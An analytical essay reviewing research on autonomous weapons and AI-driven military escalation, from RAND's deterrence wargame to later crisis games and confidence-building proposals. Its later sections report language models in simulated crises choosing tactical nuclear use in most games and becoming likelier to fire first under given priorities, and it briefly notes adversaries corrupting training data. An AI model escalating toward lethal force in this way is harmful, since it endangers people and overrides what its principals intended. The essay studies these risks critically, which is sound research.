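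An opponent may also try to defeat the restraint. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, warns that adversaries can corrupt a system's training data or learn to manipulate its behaviour. Even if the rule works perfectly, a protector that announces its ships will not answer the first shot lets the claimant fire once at each of them without reply, but a secret rule cannot reassure the claimant. Like an autonomy setting, the rule is also invisible from outside and easy to change.

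Lower stakes can also make attacks more likely. The Black Sea incident ended with one lost drone, but in RAND's game a series of such losses led one side to sink a crewed submarine.

Governments can also limit how they use the weapons. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects senior American policymakers to do this if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI models are hard to interpret. It considers the United States unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a blockade. An invasion would make that restraint much harder to maintain, since waiting for human approval could then lead to the loss of ships, and perhaps of Taiwan.

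## What later experiments and wargames found

The 2020 study ended with four recommendations for further work. RAND wanted researchers to extend deterrence theory to AI and autonomous systems and to run more wargames. It also called for assessments of the escalatory potential of new systems and of new operating concepts, meaning the ways armed forces plan to use those systems.

Systems and concepts need separate assessments because the same machine can be harmless or alarming depending on how it is used. In the island example, one unmanned submarine watching the harbour is a nuisance, but forty waiting outside the claimant's main naval base look like preparations for a first strike. Testing a single submarine would not reveal that.

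### Who took up the recommendations

Fukuda retells the study's wargame and borrows its chart of autonomous systems. Johnson uses its comparison of human and machine decision-makers and its analysis of past mistaken attacks. Sacks cites the study on signalling in an article that also proposes its own theory. The study's first recommendation was for this kind of work.

Sacks imagines a country that sets up a naval blockade with autonomous ships, programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a fixed distance. The result depends on whether the ships will reliably do this and whether the opponent has understood that they will:

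| | Opponent has understood | Opponent has not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Ships behave predictably | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| Ships behave unpredictably | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable kind, because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if someone crosses it. But that stability also depends on choosing the line well. If a patrol boat with a failed engine drifts across it, the ships will carry out their owner's threat and people will die needlessly.

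Other works raise concerns similar to RAND's. The US National Security Commission on AI warned in 2021 that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation and crisis instability. The relevant chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, does not cite the RAND study, so the similarity is not evidence that RAND influenced the commission. The commission was more confident than RAND, and judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons. The paper on escalation in The Forge does not list the study in its bibliography either, though it lists a different RAND report from 2020.

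RAND's *Disrupting Deterrence*, by Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, examined how eight emerging technologies could affect American deterrence and the stability of deterrence between states.

Work on operating concepts can easily leave escalation out. In *Aquatic Tiger*, Garlauskas describes a wargame about long-range underwater drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The main conclusions are that the drones would be useful for surveillance, clearing mines and swarming attacks in narrow waters, but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. These conclusions would help a navy decide what to buy, but they don't cover how Beijing might react to finding the drones.

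Some organisers now run the same wargame several times. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players advise the American government during a "robot insurgency". But the exercise is not about deterrence between states.

### Lost drones and lost crews

According to The Forge, *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, used wargames, surveys and discussions to compare how militaries respond to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft in similar situations. Losing a drone tended to bring milder retaliation, and Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones have a stabilising effect. RAND's game did not make this comparison.

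This agrees with how RAND's players behaved when they lost unmanned aircraft. But the drones in question were remotely piloted, so the result is evidence about removing the crew, and we can learn little from it about giving decisions to a machine.

The Forge paper argues that drones make escalation more likely because of moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when someone else, or no one, will bear the consequences. One of its cases began on 10 February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened.

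As in RAND's game, the fighting started with a machine, spread to people, and then grew into a much wider attack. But Israel escalated after destroying a drone, while the Japanese and American side in the game escalated after losing several.

A second case supports both arguments. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it and turned to cyberattacks. The Forge paper describes the shootdown as an Iranian miscalculation, since Tehran seems to have expected no serious response. Trump said publicly that killing people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone, which fits the restraint Lin-Greenberg found.

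Whether drones make war less likely overall also depends, as in the patrol example, on how much more often opponents attack them. Lin-Greenberg's research measures the response to an attack, not how often attacks happen. The cases in The Forge don't show how often they happen either, because they were chosen to illustrate the paper's argument, and drones that opponents leave alone rarely make the news.

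*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a dissertation published by RAND, studies the decision to start a war using a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost and increasing the political benefits of fighting. But the author also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention. This counts against the common fear that governments will find it much easier to win public support for wars when robots do the fighting.

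### Facing a rival with unknown AI

The 2023 crisis games at CSIS tested how people behave when they don't know what AI their opponent has. The 29 participants, each with at least ten years of national security experience, played Green, a nuclear-armed state with a small ally. The ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple, a nuclear-armed rival.

The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other knew only that Purple had some. Everything else was identical, including Purple's moves, which the organisers had scripted to become more aggressive over three rounds.

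The groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded to the initial crisis, which parts of Purple's military networks they wanted to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. They differed only in the third round, after Purple had attacked airfields, ports, radars and satellites. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave a way out of the conflict, while those who didn't know chose a harsher conventional response, hoping that force would make up for their lack of information.

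That result fits RAND's argument that deterrence now requires people to understand the opponent's machines. CSIS suggests the result may also point to a new kind of inadvertent escalation, in which a country tests a rival's forces to learn what their AI can do and the rival mistakes the test for an attack.

Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the lack of other differences between them can't support CSIS's argument against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. CSIS itself proposes adding a rival without AI in future games.

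The sample is also small, so a large effect could have gone undetected. For example, if 6 of 15 players in one group (40 per cent) and 10 of 14 in the other (71 per cent) had chosen a harsh response, the difference would not have been statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such comparisons.

The one significant result also calls for caution. CSIS reports six main comparisons between the groups. If they were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The players also discussed their choices together, so one persuasive person could have influenced a whole room.

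In their discussions, some players feared that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack, much as RAND predicts. Others thought a machine might be less prone to false alarms. Wars are rare and reconnaissance is routine, so a system trained on past behaviour should rate war as unlikely even when flights increase. That would also make it slow to recognise a real attack.

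Players also worried about cutting Purple's communications. An algorithm without new information might keep giving advice based on an outdated picture of the battle, whereas a commander who loses contact with headquarters may wait.

### When an AI weapon misfires

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, studied accidental escalation with a much larger sample, 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia vessels.

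Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers randomly varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. Whatever the team advised, the president then used the weapon, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The team then had to plan its next step. The organisers also randomly varied whether China wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

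China's posture affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The experts responded to what they thought their opponent wanted. A somewhat more accurate weapon would cause fewer accidents, but if real governments behave the same way, clear signals may do more than that added accuracy to prevent a war once an accident has happened.

However, every team had to deal with a misfiring AI weapon, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have reacted differently to a mistake by a human gunner. All the players were also on the side that fired, and they knew the weapon had not worked as intended. Players on the Chinese side would have had to decide whether to believe the American explanation, which is a harder test of crisis stability.

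### Rules for unmanned ships and aircraft

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed confidence-building measures to prevent such incidents. These are steps that states take to build trust and avoid unintended war. An early example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

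The paper argues that these measures matter even if the machines work properly. A human officer can disregard an order that no longer makes sense, but an autonomous ship will keep following its programming. Leaders who deploy such ships in a crisis therefore commit themselves to actions they may later regret.

*Avoiding accidental armageddon*, in Breaking Defense, describes a tabletop game that CNAS and the Hoover Institution later used to explore possible rules. The game was set six years in the future in the South China Sea, where the United States was supporting the Philippines against China. Both powers had large fleets of unmanned submarines, ships and aircraft. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who led the project, prepared options ranging from an American statement of principles to extensive negotiations with Beijing.

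The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by doing so, since it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. Accidents could still happen if only one side followed the rules, but the danger would be greater if neither did.

Existing rules have gaps for uncrewed craft. Some require a lookout on duty at all times, which is impossible with nobody aboard. The recommendations from CNAS (2024) include radio frequencies for communication between crewed and uncrewed craft, and bans on blinding the sensors that prevent collisions and on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft.

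CNAS also wants a way for a country to indicate that it has lost control of a vehicle. This would help the other side tell an error from a deliberate attack, but a country could send the same signal after an attack it had ordered. Either side could also exempt its uncrewed systems from every rule except the nuclear one, at any time and for as long as required. Governments would be most tempted to do so in a serious crisis, when the rules would be most valuable.

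The game produced expert advice about these rules but didn't test how well they would work. Much the same is true of the exercise in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), an Institute for Security and Technology study of AI in nuclear command systems. The institute reports that interviews, panels and a tabletop exercise "validated many well-established risks", including the risk that an attacker could corrupt the data an algorithm relies on and cause inadvertent escalation. Expert agreement is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't establish how likely the danger is.

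### Language models as national leaders

In RAND's game, people had to imagine how AI would behave, but researchers can now have real AI systems make the decisions. In one of the best-known experiments, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play nuclear crises against each other in 21 match-ups. Panda and Reddie explain that each model had to reflect on the situation, forecast what its opponent would do and then act. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent.

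Panda and Reddie think the models' training text is a plausible explanation. Strategists such as Kahn and Schelling wrote at length about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public statements will get a distorted picture of how leaders think.

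League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the games themselves may cause the escalation. The two researchers, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. When the models chose their own aims, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use.

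League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the question. Their games also differed from Payne's because the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying the objectives and the type of moves separately.

The objective is the only change League and Dawson report between their second and third versions, so models can apparently escalate without a menu. Neither set of games included a menu without a fixed objective. If models escalated under those conditions too, objectives could not be the whole explanation.

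Lamparth and colleagues found another sign that instructions matter when they gave their Taiwan Strait game to three older OpenAI models. In one comparison, they added the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 then became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose the option of holding fire unless fired upon.

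The models may have been following the president's order of priorities, since shooting first can protect a crew. That is still a problem if the president expected the third priority to restrain them. It is a small example of how hard it is, as RAND describes, to get machines to understand their own side's intentions.

The models also didn't reproduce the behaviour of human teams very well. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Telling the models that their simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. All three models are now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones.

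In at least one exercise, the AI was more cautious than people. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compares a human team with an AI team in a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis. The humans repeatedly raised the stakes to show they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This shows that language models do not escalate in every crisis game, though one exercise cannot establish that AI is generally more peaceful.

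Researchers are now turning such comparisons into standard tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates leading models in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. This is close to RAND's recommendation to assess new systems, but the benchmark tests models that could advise leaders, and does not test weapons.

A language model in these games plays a national leader, reads a description of the crisis and can choose among diplomacy, threats and war, whereas an autonomous missile defence has a few seconds of sensor data and decides only whether to fire. The closest equivalent to Payne's models in RAND's game was Laoshi, China's decision-support system. A model that tends to make nuclear threats would be a dangerous adviser, but its record in such games is very little evidence of whether an unmanned ship would fire on a fishing boat.

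### Machine speed and real wars

None of these experiments tests RAND's finding that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The human players had time to talk. The language models took turns, so each side could consider its reply before anything else happened, no matter how quickly the other chose its move.

By 2026 autonomous drones and ground robots had become an important part of the fighting in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine were already in a full-scale war before these weapons became common, so the fighting offers some evidence about them but cannot show whether they would turn a crisis into a war, which is the situation RAND had in mind.

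The war in Gaza shows how machine speed can affect decisions even when people formally approve each attack. The Forge cites reporting that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying people to target, produced more than 37,000 potential targets early in the war. Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each, which left little time to investigate. The pressure to decide quickly came from the number of recommendations, so it could arise without autonomous weapons.

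Horowitz (2026) suggests that people may become less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as they gain knowledge and experience of AI. RAND also lists inexperience among the causes of escalation. But Horowitz, writing about nuclear weapons, thinks AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. More experience with AI would not protect a country whose missiles an opponent could destroy on the ground.

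A direct test of whether machine speed causes escalation would need two automated forces that react to each other while human leaders try to keep up. Researchers could run both forces' control software in a simulation and repeat the same crisis, delaying reports to the leaders by ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes. If longer delays led to more escalation, speed would be a likely cause. If they made no difference, Fukuda's explanation of RAND's game, which does not depend on speed, would be more plausible.
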